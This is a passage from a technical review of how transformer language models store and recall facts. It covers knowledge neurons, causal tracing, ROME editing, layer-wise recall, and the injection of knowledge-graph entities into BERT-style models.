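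Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue, in part, that an edit should carry over to other statements of the same fact. They used a later editing method, ROME, to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". However, unedited models also have trouble with reversals. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites work in which models trained on "A is B" failed to infer that B is A. If a model stores the two directions separately, an edit that changes only one may have correctly changed a narrower kind of memory. Whether to call that memory "knowledge" is mostly a question of definition.

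*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a different objection, that high attribution can identify neurons that direct information without storing it. It repeated the scoring on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to a group of 27 that the study had already identified as a routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average.

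The rise is odd, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower that probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons could explain it, as could a ranking that includes large negative scores. The objection also does not transfer easily to BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. Still, it exposes a weakness in the procedure, because requiring a neuron to appear across all wordings of one fact does not exclude neurons that appear for every fact.

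### Different neurons for different wordings

Step 4 assumes that paraphrases of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, also with ParaRel. They made a separate list of neurons for each wording and calculated a consistency score:

CS = (neurons on at least two of the lists) / (neurons on any of the lists)

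If three wordings give the lists {a, b}, {a, c} and {d, e}, the score is 1/5, because only one of the five neurons, *a*, appears twice. The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold fixed for each model. By this test, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B were inconsistent under all three attribution methods.

These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores were low for all facts. Even the "consistent" facts had an average score of only 0.16 in LLaMA3-8B with Dai and colleagues' method, and about five-sixths of their neurons appeared for only one wording. Agreement among the three methods provides limited support, because all of them build on integrated gradients and could share its errors.

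In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the relevant feed-forward weights to zero, then scored the result from 0 to 1 on the original wording, other wordings and unrelated questions. They also measured the rise in perplexity on small samples of ordinary text. The table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B.

| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
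|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons with steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording did affect them, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and damaged unrelated answers.

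The last row uses Chen and colleagues' own selection rule. It scores each neuron as *β*₁*μ* − *β*₂*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its attribution scores across the wordings, and *β*₁ and *β*₂ weight the two. The rule therefore favours neurons that contribute steadily across wordings. Edits to the selected neurons transferred to other wordings as well as edits for consistent facts did, with little damage elsewhere. Inconsistent facts must therefore depend on some neurons that are shared across wordings, which the separate lists tend to miss. However, no edit in the table scored above 0.36 on the wording it targeted, so none of these sets of neurons comes close to holding the whole fact.

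Chen and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to a query rather than a fact, and that attention selects which ones become active. When they reduced the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell sharply, while those of random neurons and of neurons for other wordings changed little. This fits the key-value description of the feed-forward layer, in which attention brings the words of the question into the hidden state, so two wordings can match different keys and still lead to the same answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* reports that models also store facts from pretraining separately for different task formats.

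### One meaning per neuron, many neurons per fact

A separate dispute in late 2026 concerned whether individual neurons are intelligible at all. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they mostly are. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. One neuron, for example, responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

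In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured neuron activity in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others, but some had several unrelated roles.

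A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts cover everything a model does to predict a token, including grammar, so they don't measure how many neurons are behind a fact. But they make it less likely that a large model's prediction depends on only four neurons.

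The clearest evidence on facts comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November. Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model reached its answer.

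One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one meaning on the output side but takes part in two unrelated facts. Switching it off could damage both, although neither fact is stored in it. Cammarata's claim can therefore be right even if few facts have their own neurons. Dai and colleagues' results also fit this account, since BERT kept an average of about 71% of the correct answer's probability after losing a fact's supposed knowledge neurons.

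Distributed storage also makes it hard to tell whether an edit has deleted a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Hidden rather than deleted facts could also explain the higher perplexities in Dai and colleagues' erasure test.

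Some neurons may instead be specific to the subject of a fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reverses the design of the BERT experiments by keeping the subject fixed and varying the attribute, to find neurons that matter for many facts about the same person or thing. It found such neurons in early layers, where they seem to give the model access to facts about the subject. Not every subject had such a neuron, and even where one exists, the model may have other ways to retrieve the same facts.

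## How a stored fact is recalled across the layers

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, splits "The Space Needle is in the city of" into nine tokens. The subject's name ends with the token "le", and the model has to produce "Seattle" from the hidden state at the final token, "of". In this kind of model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "le" is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the height or the architect. Anything the model recalls at "le" must therefore concern the Space Needle in general, while the state at "of" can draw on both the subject and the words after it. Most experiments on recall interfere with the model at these two tokens and measure the effect on the answer.

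### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
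3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean version. The later layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of the state at token *i* and layer *l* is the amount of probability that the correct answer regains:

IE(*i*, *l*) = *P*(answer, corrupted run with state (*i*, *l*) restored) − *P*(answer, corrupted run)

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer maps where restoration helps. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for the Space Needle prompt, noise cut GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised that probability to 0.601, the state's indirect effect would be 0.6.

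Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the prompt's last token also had large effects in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from that position.

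Restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states while holding that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the effect of those states must depend on feed-forward layers further up. The researchers therefore proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact.

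### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test this, Meng and colleagues tried to write a false fact into one layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only *W*, the matrix that turns a feed-forward layer's neuron activations into its output. In ROME, the "key" *k* is the whole list of activations at a token, and the "value" is the layer's output, *Wk*. A single fact therefore involves all the active memory slots in the layer.

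Suppose the new fact is that the Space Needle is in Paris. If *k*\* is the subject's key and *v*\* is the output that would make the model answer "Paris", the edited matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ records which activations tend to occur together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by

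(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*)

If the ratio for the Eiffel Tower is 0.05, the layer's output for it moves by 5% of the change made for the Space Needle. Among all matrices that map *k*\* to *v*\*, ROME's has the smallest squared error on the layer's existing associations. The change to the matrix is one column multiplied by one row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update.

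ROME makes three assumptions about keys and values:

- A subject has roughly the same key in any text. ROME averages the key over 50 short random passages that precede the name.
- A single output at the subject's last token can carry the new fact. ROME finds *v*\* by gradient descent, raising the probability of "Paris" while keeping predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
- The layer behaves as a linear memory, and *C* adequately describes what else it stores.

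The second assumption is hard to meet because the same output must also let the model answer questions about the building's height and architect. The "is a" prompt mainly preserves the model's representation of what kind of thing the subject is.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures give the share of prompts for which the new answer became more probable than the true one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remained more probable than the new one.

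| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME reliably changed the targeted fact with little damage to facts about similar subjects, though the test only required the new answer to outrank the true one, which is easier than becoming the model's top prediction. Edits worked best at the subject's last token. Their effect on reworded prompts peaked at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the tracing effect peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

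### Tracing does not predict where edits work

The agreement between layers 15 and 18 is based on averages. Hase and colleagues checked it separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the usual editing range of layers 4–9, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better in a layer where that fact has a large tracing effect. They measured an edit's success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

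The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect accounts for some of this. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. However, the pattern also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest in an artificial task that closely resembled tracing, in which the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise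 on the subject. Even in that task, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. If so, tracing would show where the model carries the information in an ordinary run, but not where an edit would work best. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's hidden state must pass through for the model to recall a fact. These sets often had gaps, and no single layer or block of layers was responsible for a fact, which supports the idea that storage is spread out.

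A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained small edits to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. Editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 that seemed to encode truthfulness. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and in five cases the single edit matched fine-tuning across all heads. Truthfulness is not a stored fact, but the same reasoning applies to ROME. Changing the Space Needle's location by editing layer 6 does not show that the location was stored there.

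The main reply to Hase and colleagues is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which accepts their result about causal tracing but rejects the broader conclusion that knowing where facts are doesn't help. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to pick out the parts that put an answer into its final form. They looked instead for the feed-forward layers that first add the fact to the subject's hidden state. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained a simple classifier on the hidden states after each layer and chose the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change which sport Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B associated with 16 or 64 athletes.

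When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, these models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other places. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the original answers returned, compared with as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. This test was informative for only one of their tasks, because the original answers were too easy or too hard to recover in the others. Still, the multiple-choice result is good evidence that where a model is edited affects how well the edit carries over to a new format, which Hase and colleagues did not test.

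Later work has mostly confirmed that the subject's last token matters, but results on which layers matter are less consistent. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) again found the strongest effects at that token in GPT-J, two Qwen models and Llama-3-8B. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), however, changing "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" moved the traced layer from 18 to 14, and three prompts about the Eiffel Tower were traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. *Moir* (2026) reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

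Even average profiles don't reliably identify the best layers to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden tokens over several passes. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) recommends using the gradients of the old and new facts to choose layers instead.

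### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves through a model when it recalls a fact, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. They identified three stages by blocking particular steps.

In the first stage, enrichment, early feed-forward layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token. When the researchers projected this state onto the vocabulary, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In later layers, on average, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it.

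Next, attention carries the relation to the prompt's last token. In the Space Needle example, the state at "of" would now represent a request for a city. Attention heads in the upper layers then use it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state.

The table gives the main blocking results. The researchers blocked attention between two tokens by setting the corresponding scores to minus infinity, which makes the softmax weights zero. They did this in 9 neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or 5 of GPT-J, because information might otherwise pass through the next layer. They blocked feed-forward or attention layers by setting their outputs at the subject's last token to zero in up to ten consecutive layers.

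| Blocked step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Attention from the last token to the subject, middle-to-upper layers | Probability of the answer fell by up to 60% |
| Attention from the last token to the other words, at earlier layers | Probability of the answer fell by 35–45% |
| Early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token (GPT-2 XL) | Share of related words fell by about 88% |
| Attention outputs at the subject's last token (GPT-2 XL) | Share of related words fell by less than 30% |

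To find where extraction happens, the researchers projected each layer's output at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, it was for at least one attention layer in 68.2% of prompts, and for at least one feed-forward layer in 31.3%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention does more than copy the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since replacing the subject's state with a version from an earlier layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

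Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, a head's weights mapped one of the subject's tokens to a set of ten top-scoring tokens that included the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads. The measurement is approximate because it applies the weights to the tokens' initial vectors, whereas the head receives states that earlier layers have modified.

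*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this sequence as the standard account, refined by evidence that contributions from several mechanisms add up to the answer. The roles of attention and feed-forward layers also vary between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models.

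### Where newly trained facts act

Facts that a model learns after pretraining might follow a different route. Causal tracing is poorly suited to testing this, because restoring a hidden state also brings back everything that earlier layers put into it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore moved weights between models instead of hidden states. They fine-tuned a model on new facts, then ran the original model with fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen tokens. At token *t*, each weight matrix *c* is

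*θ*_c(*t*) = *θ*_c from the fine-tuned model if *γ*_c(*t*) = 1, and from the original model if *γ*_c(*t*) = 0.

The researchers set the switches *γ*. If they set all the switches at one token to 1, for example, the fine-tuned model processes that token and the original model processes the other tokens.

The main training set described 1,000 invented films with real actors, with about ten short texts per film. The researchers then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and small versions of Gemma and Llama 3.

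Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the prompt's last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. The new fact can therefore enter through enrichment, when the model processes the name, or through late recall at the last token, which can work even if the original model processed the name. Gemma showed the same overall pattern after training on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, although each route was weaker on its own.

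To examine late recall more closely, Nief and colleagues trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. The first model learned the form of the task but not the reversed fact, as is usual with reversals. They then moved weights from the second model to the first at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama, most of the accuracy came from the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model and the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads.

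Nief and colleagues contrast this with Geva and colleagues' finding that attention does most of the extraction. They suggest that the results differ because blocking a component destroys information that grafting preserves. The choice of models may explain as much of the difference. In GPT-2 XL, the only model both studies used, late recall was weak and enrichment was strong, which fits Geva and colleagues' account. Gemma and Llama are newer and may rely more on their final feed-forward layers, at least for facts learned in fine-tuning.

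### Knowledge and reasoning by layer

The common claim that a model handles knowledge in its lower layers and reasoning in its upper ones is a simplification. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for layer-by-layer differences between knowledge and reasoning tasks across 24 benchmarks. The researchers first ran the questions through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how many entries of the final token's hidden state were close to zero. The benchmarks differed in the lower layers, but much of the difference came from how the questions ended. Adding "Answer:" to every question considerably changed how the benchmarks ranked on this measure. Knowledge and reasoning tasks did not differ significantly with or without the added word.

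Training a linear classifier to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the hidden state just before the model answered showed a clearer difference between knowledge and reasoning. On two knowledge benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models tested. On two reasoning benchmarks, its accuracy for Llama and OLMo stayed close to that of always guessing the most common option, and for Qwen it rose only modestly. For Qwen, the classifier beat that baseline by at most 69 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 11 on MathQA.

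The rise on knowledge questions is consistent with late extraction, because the classifier read the prompt's last token. The rise shows when an answer becomes available at that token, but not which layers stored it. Wang and colleagues did not intervene in the models, and they describe their results as associations.

### Where to attach new parameters

A module attached to a layer normally runs at every token, so its designer chooses the depth and type of layer but not the token. In an early or middle feed-forward layer, the module can add a new fact to the subject's hidden state before attention carries it to the last token. In the last few layers, the module can usually use only what attention has already brought to the last token. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that late placement can work in Gemma and Llama but is a poor choice for GPT-2 XL. Placing modules at both depths would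 cover both routes, but would add parameters and create more chances to disturb other answers.

If facts can be added to only one range of layers, the early and middle feed-forward layers are the better default. Hase and colleagues found them the most dependable place for edits, and Guo and colleagues found that edits to fact-lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions. Both teams changed existing weights, so the advantage may be smaller for added ones. There is also a case for including attention, particularly its output matrix, because some heads appear to store facts and that matrix is important in late recall.

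Causal tracing is not precise enough to choose the exact layer for a module, so a designer has to train the module at several depths and compare the results on reworded questions and unrelated facts. Kformer similarly compared different layers for adding memory slots to the feed-forward network.

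## Transformers that take in entities from a knowledge graph

Some of the earliest designs for adding facts to a transformer predate the experiments on recall. In 2019, three research groups connected BERT to a knowledge graph, so that the model received information about the people, places and things in a text along with the text itself. Their systems, ERNIE, KnowBERT and K-BERT, share four steps:

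1. Find the mentions, which are the words that name something in the graph.
2. Match each mention to an entry. "Prince", for example, could be the musician or a royal title.
3. Turn the entry into a vector, or its triples into words.
4. Mix the result into the model's hidden states or its input.

Researchers call the first two steps entity linking. A mistake there carries through the rest, because the wrong Prince brings the wrong facts.

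### Vectors from triples

ERNIE gets its vectors from TransE, a method that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in 2013 in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. TransE gives every entity and every relation a vector, and trains them so that each true triple satisfies

subject + relation ≈ object

The training program also makes a false triple by replacing the subject or the object with a random entity. It then minimises

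max(0, *γ* + *d*(*s* + *r*, *o*) − *d*(*s*′ + *r*, *o*′))

Here *d* is a distance, *s*′ and *o*′ belong to the false triple, and *γ* is the margin by which the false triple should fit worse. Suppose Baku is (0.6, 0.8), "capital of" is (0.2, −0.2) and Azerbaijan is (0.8, 0.6). The true triple fits exactly, with a distance of 0. If Georgia is (1, 0), its distance from Baku + "capital of" is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With *γ* = 1 the loss is 0.2, so training pushes Georgia further away. Entity vectors have length 1, which stops training from lowering the loss by making them longer.

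A TransE vector is closer to a rough summary of an entity than to a list of its facts. The rule pulls everyone born in Florence towards the same point, for instance, although their other facts differ. Testing about 15,000 entities from Freebase, an older knowledge graph, Bordes and colleagues found that the right entity ranked in the top ten for only 42.7% of a sample of the training triples, although some of the entities ranked above it were also correct answers.

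### Mixing entity vectors into BERT

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, trained their model on Wikipedia text whose mentions were matched to Wikidata entries. Most of the datasets for fine-tuning had no such links, so the researchers added them with an existing tool called TAGME. (Baidu released an unrelated model, also called ERNIE, that year.) They used fixed TransE vectors of 100 numbers for about 5 million entities. ERNIE's first six layers process only text. In each of the other six, tokens attend to tokens and entities attend to entities, and the layer then combines the first token of each mention, *w*, with its entity, *e*:

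*h* = *f*(*W*₁*w* + *W*₂*e* + *b*₁)

*w*′ = *f*(*W*₃*h* + *b*₂) and *e*′ = *f*(*W*₄*h* + *b*₃)

The new vectors *w*′ and *e*′ go to the next layer. A token with no entity goes through the same calculation without the *W*₂*e* term.

ERNIE starts from BERT's weights and trains them further along with its new weights. In addition to BERT's tasks, it learns to predict which entity in a passage a token refers to. To prepare the model for linking errors, training hides 15% of the links between tokens and entities and replaces the entity in another 5% with a random one.

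Zhang and colleagues reported gains over BERT on three datasets, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. On Open Entity, where a model assigns broad types to a named thing, F1 rose from 73.56 to 75.56. On TACRED, where it identifies the relation a sentence states between two names, F1 rose from 66.00 to 67.97. On FewRel, a similar task, F1 rose from 84.89 to 88.32, but only to 85.79 when they left out the entity vectors during fine-tuning.

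KnowBERT does the linking inside the network. As Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, describe it, a fixed dictionary proposes up to 30 entries for each mention, each with a prior probability *p*ₖ. KnowBERT condenses the mention's hidden states into a vector *s*, and a small network computes a score for each entry from *p*ₖ and the dot product *s*·*e*ₖ. After discarding low scores, KnowBERT converts the others to weights *a*ₖ with softmax and updates the mention:

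*s*′ = *s* + Σ *a*ₖ*e*ₖ

If two entries remain plausible, the mention receives a mixture of both. Every token in the text then attends to the updated mentions and adds the result to its own hidden state.

KnowBERT adds entity information between layers 10 and 11 of BERT's 12, much later than the layers where edits work best. In early trials with WordNet, a graph of word meanings, adding it at a lower layer made predictions worse. KnowBERT may depend less on later layers because its own attention step spreads the information across the text.

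KnowBERT recalled facts better than BERT. Peters and colleagues turned 90,000 Wikidata facts into sentences, hid the subject or object, and scored each model by the average of 1/rank of the correct answer. BERT-base scored 0.09, BERT-large 0.11 and KnowBERT 0.26, or 0.31 with WordNet added. The Wikipedia version has 141 million parameters in its table of entities but runs only 8% slower than BERT-base, because it reads just a few entries for each text. The test supports adding entity vectors but not using a graph to make them, because that version's entity vectors came from Wikipedia descriptions rather than triples, and early trials with vectors from Wikidata relations brought no improvement.

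Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge*, that KnowBERT's training also changes BERT's own weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. K-Adapter, a later design, avoids this by keeping the base model frozen.

### Putting triples into the sentence

K-BERT inserts facts into a sentence as words, so it needs no entity vectors. For example, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *K-BERT*, expand "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" to "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". Two changes stop the inserted words from garbling the sentence.

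BERT represents word order by adding a position vector to each token. K-BERT numbers the original words as if nothing had been inserted between them, so "is" still directly follows "Cook". The inserted word "CEO" gets the same position as "is", because it starts a branch from "Cook".

The other change limits which tokens can attend to each other. K-BERT computes attention weights as

softmax((*QK*ᵀ + *M*)/√*d*)

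where *M*ᵢⱼ is 0 if tokens *i* and *j* are in the same branch and −∞ if they aren't, which blocks attention between them. "Apple" can therefore affect "Cook" but not "visiting". In the next layer, "visiting" can attend to "Cook", whose hidden state now contains something about Apple. The fact reaches the rest of the sentence only through the name it describes.

K-BERT adds no parameters and uses the graph only during fine-tuning and inference, so users can correct a triple without repeating the pretraining. In Chinese medical records, a graph of just 13,864 triples raised F1 for recognising medical names from 92.5 to 94.2. The graphs made little difference when classifying reviews as positive or negative. When Liu and colleagues let all tokens attend to each other, K-BERT did worse than plain BERT on legal questions, so added facts can hurt performance if every token can attend to them.

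An English version of K-BERT had less success. Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested it ten times on judging how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human ratings was 85.73 for BERT, 85.66 for K-BERT and 85.65 for K-BERT with hand-picked facts. Selecting facts by hand therefore didn't help on this task, but they found significant gains on knowledge-driven tasks when they kept irrelevant facts to a minimum.

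### Training on the graph and discarding it

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, used the graph only for training. They started from RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text. KEPLER has no table of entity vectors. To represent Baku, the model reads a description of Baku from Wikipedia, and the output is the entity's vector. Training minimises the sum of two losses, the usual one for predicting hidden words and a graph loss based on TransE:

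*L* = −log σ(*γ* − *d*(*s* + *r*, *o*)) − log σ(*d*(*s*′ + *r*, *o*′) − *γ*)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the true triple's distance is well below *γ* and the false triple's is well above it. Both losses adjust the same weights, and the finished model runs exactly like RoBERTa, with no linker or graph. On the TACRED training set, KEPLER took 152 seconds to run, compared with 194 for a RoBERTa version of ERNIE, which needed another 780 for linking. But changing a fact in KEPLER requires retraining, whereas K-BERT's graph, or a store of facts that the model reads by attention, can still be edited after training.

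KEPLER scored 72.0 on TACRED, against 70.7 for the original RoBERTa and 70.2 for a RoBERTa that Wang and colleagues trained further on the same ordinary text. When they trained with the graph loss alone, the score fell to 62.0 because the model lost some of its general language ability.

The evidence that KEPLER stored new facts is weaker. On LAMA's Wikidata facts it scored 24.6%, above the further-trained RoBERTa's 23.2% but no better than the original RoBERTa's 24.7%. The graph loss may mainly have offset damage from the extra training on text. The evidence from TACRED is somewhat stronger. When the models saw only the names of the two entities, KEPLER scored 48.9 and the further-trained RoBERTa 46.8, so KEPLER did associate some relations with names.

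Wang and colleagues also rebuilt the two vector-based designs, ERNIE and KnowBERT, on RoBERTa, and the designs lost most of their advantage. On TACRED, ERNIE scored 70.7, the same as RoBERTa, and KnowBERT scored 70.9. On a medical version of FewRel, both usually did worse than RoBERTa. A stronger base model may already have learned what the entity vectors added to BERT.

### Random facts in place of correct ones

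Adding a graph can also mean adding layers, training or longer input, any of which could raise a model's score even if the facts don't help. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the facts mattered by replacing those matched to each text with random facts from the same graph, in both fine-tuning and testing. In three of the systems, they then replaced the facts with Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve).

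The comparison of matched and random facts covered 12 datasets, with five runs of each setup. The models tested were ERNIE, KnowBERT, K-BERT, LUKE, which adds Wikipedia entities to RoBERTa, and KeBioLM, a biomedical model. The table gives accuracy for WiC and F1 for the other datasets, with the spread over the runs.

| System and task | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, entity types (Open Entity) | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 | 75.07 ± 0.06 |
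| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 63.79 ± 3.60 | 63.73 ± 3.64 | not reported |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 87.87 ± 0.33 | 85.62 ± 0.26 | not reported |
| KnowBERT, word meanings (WiC) | 69.53 ± 1.24 | 69.25 ± 1.09 | not reported |
| K-BERT, medical names | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 93.89 ± 0.33 | 93.79 ± 0.32 |
| LUKE, questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 | 92.33 ± 0.04 |

On KeBioLM's five datasets, matched facts did better on two, random facts did better on two, and one was a tie.

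The strongest of these results are ERNIE's on Open Entity and K-BERT's on medical names. Their published gains over BERT were 2.0 and 1.7 points. Given the spread across runs, matched facts could be better than random ones by only about half a point. The TACRED and WiC scores varied too much between runs to rule out a useful gain.

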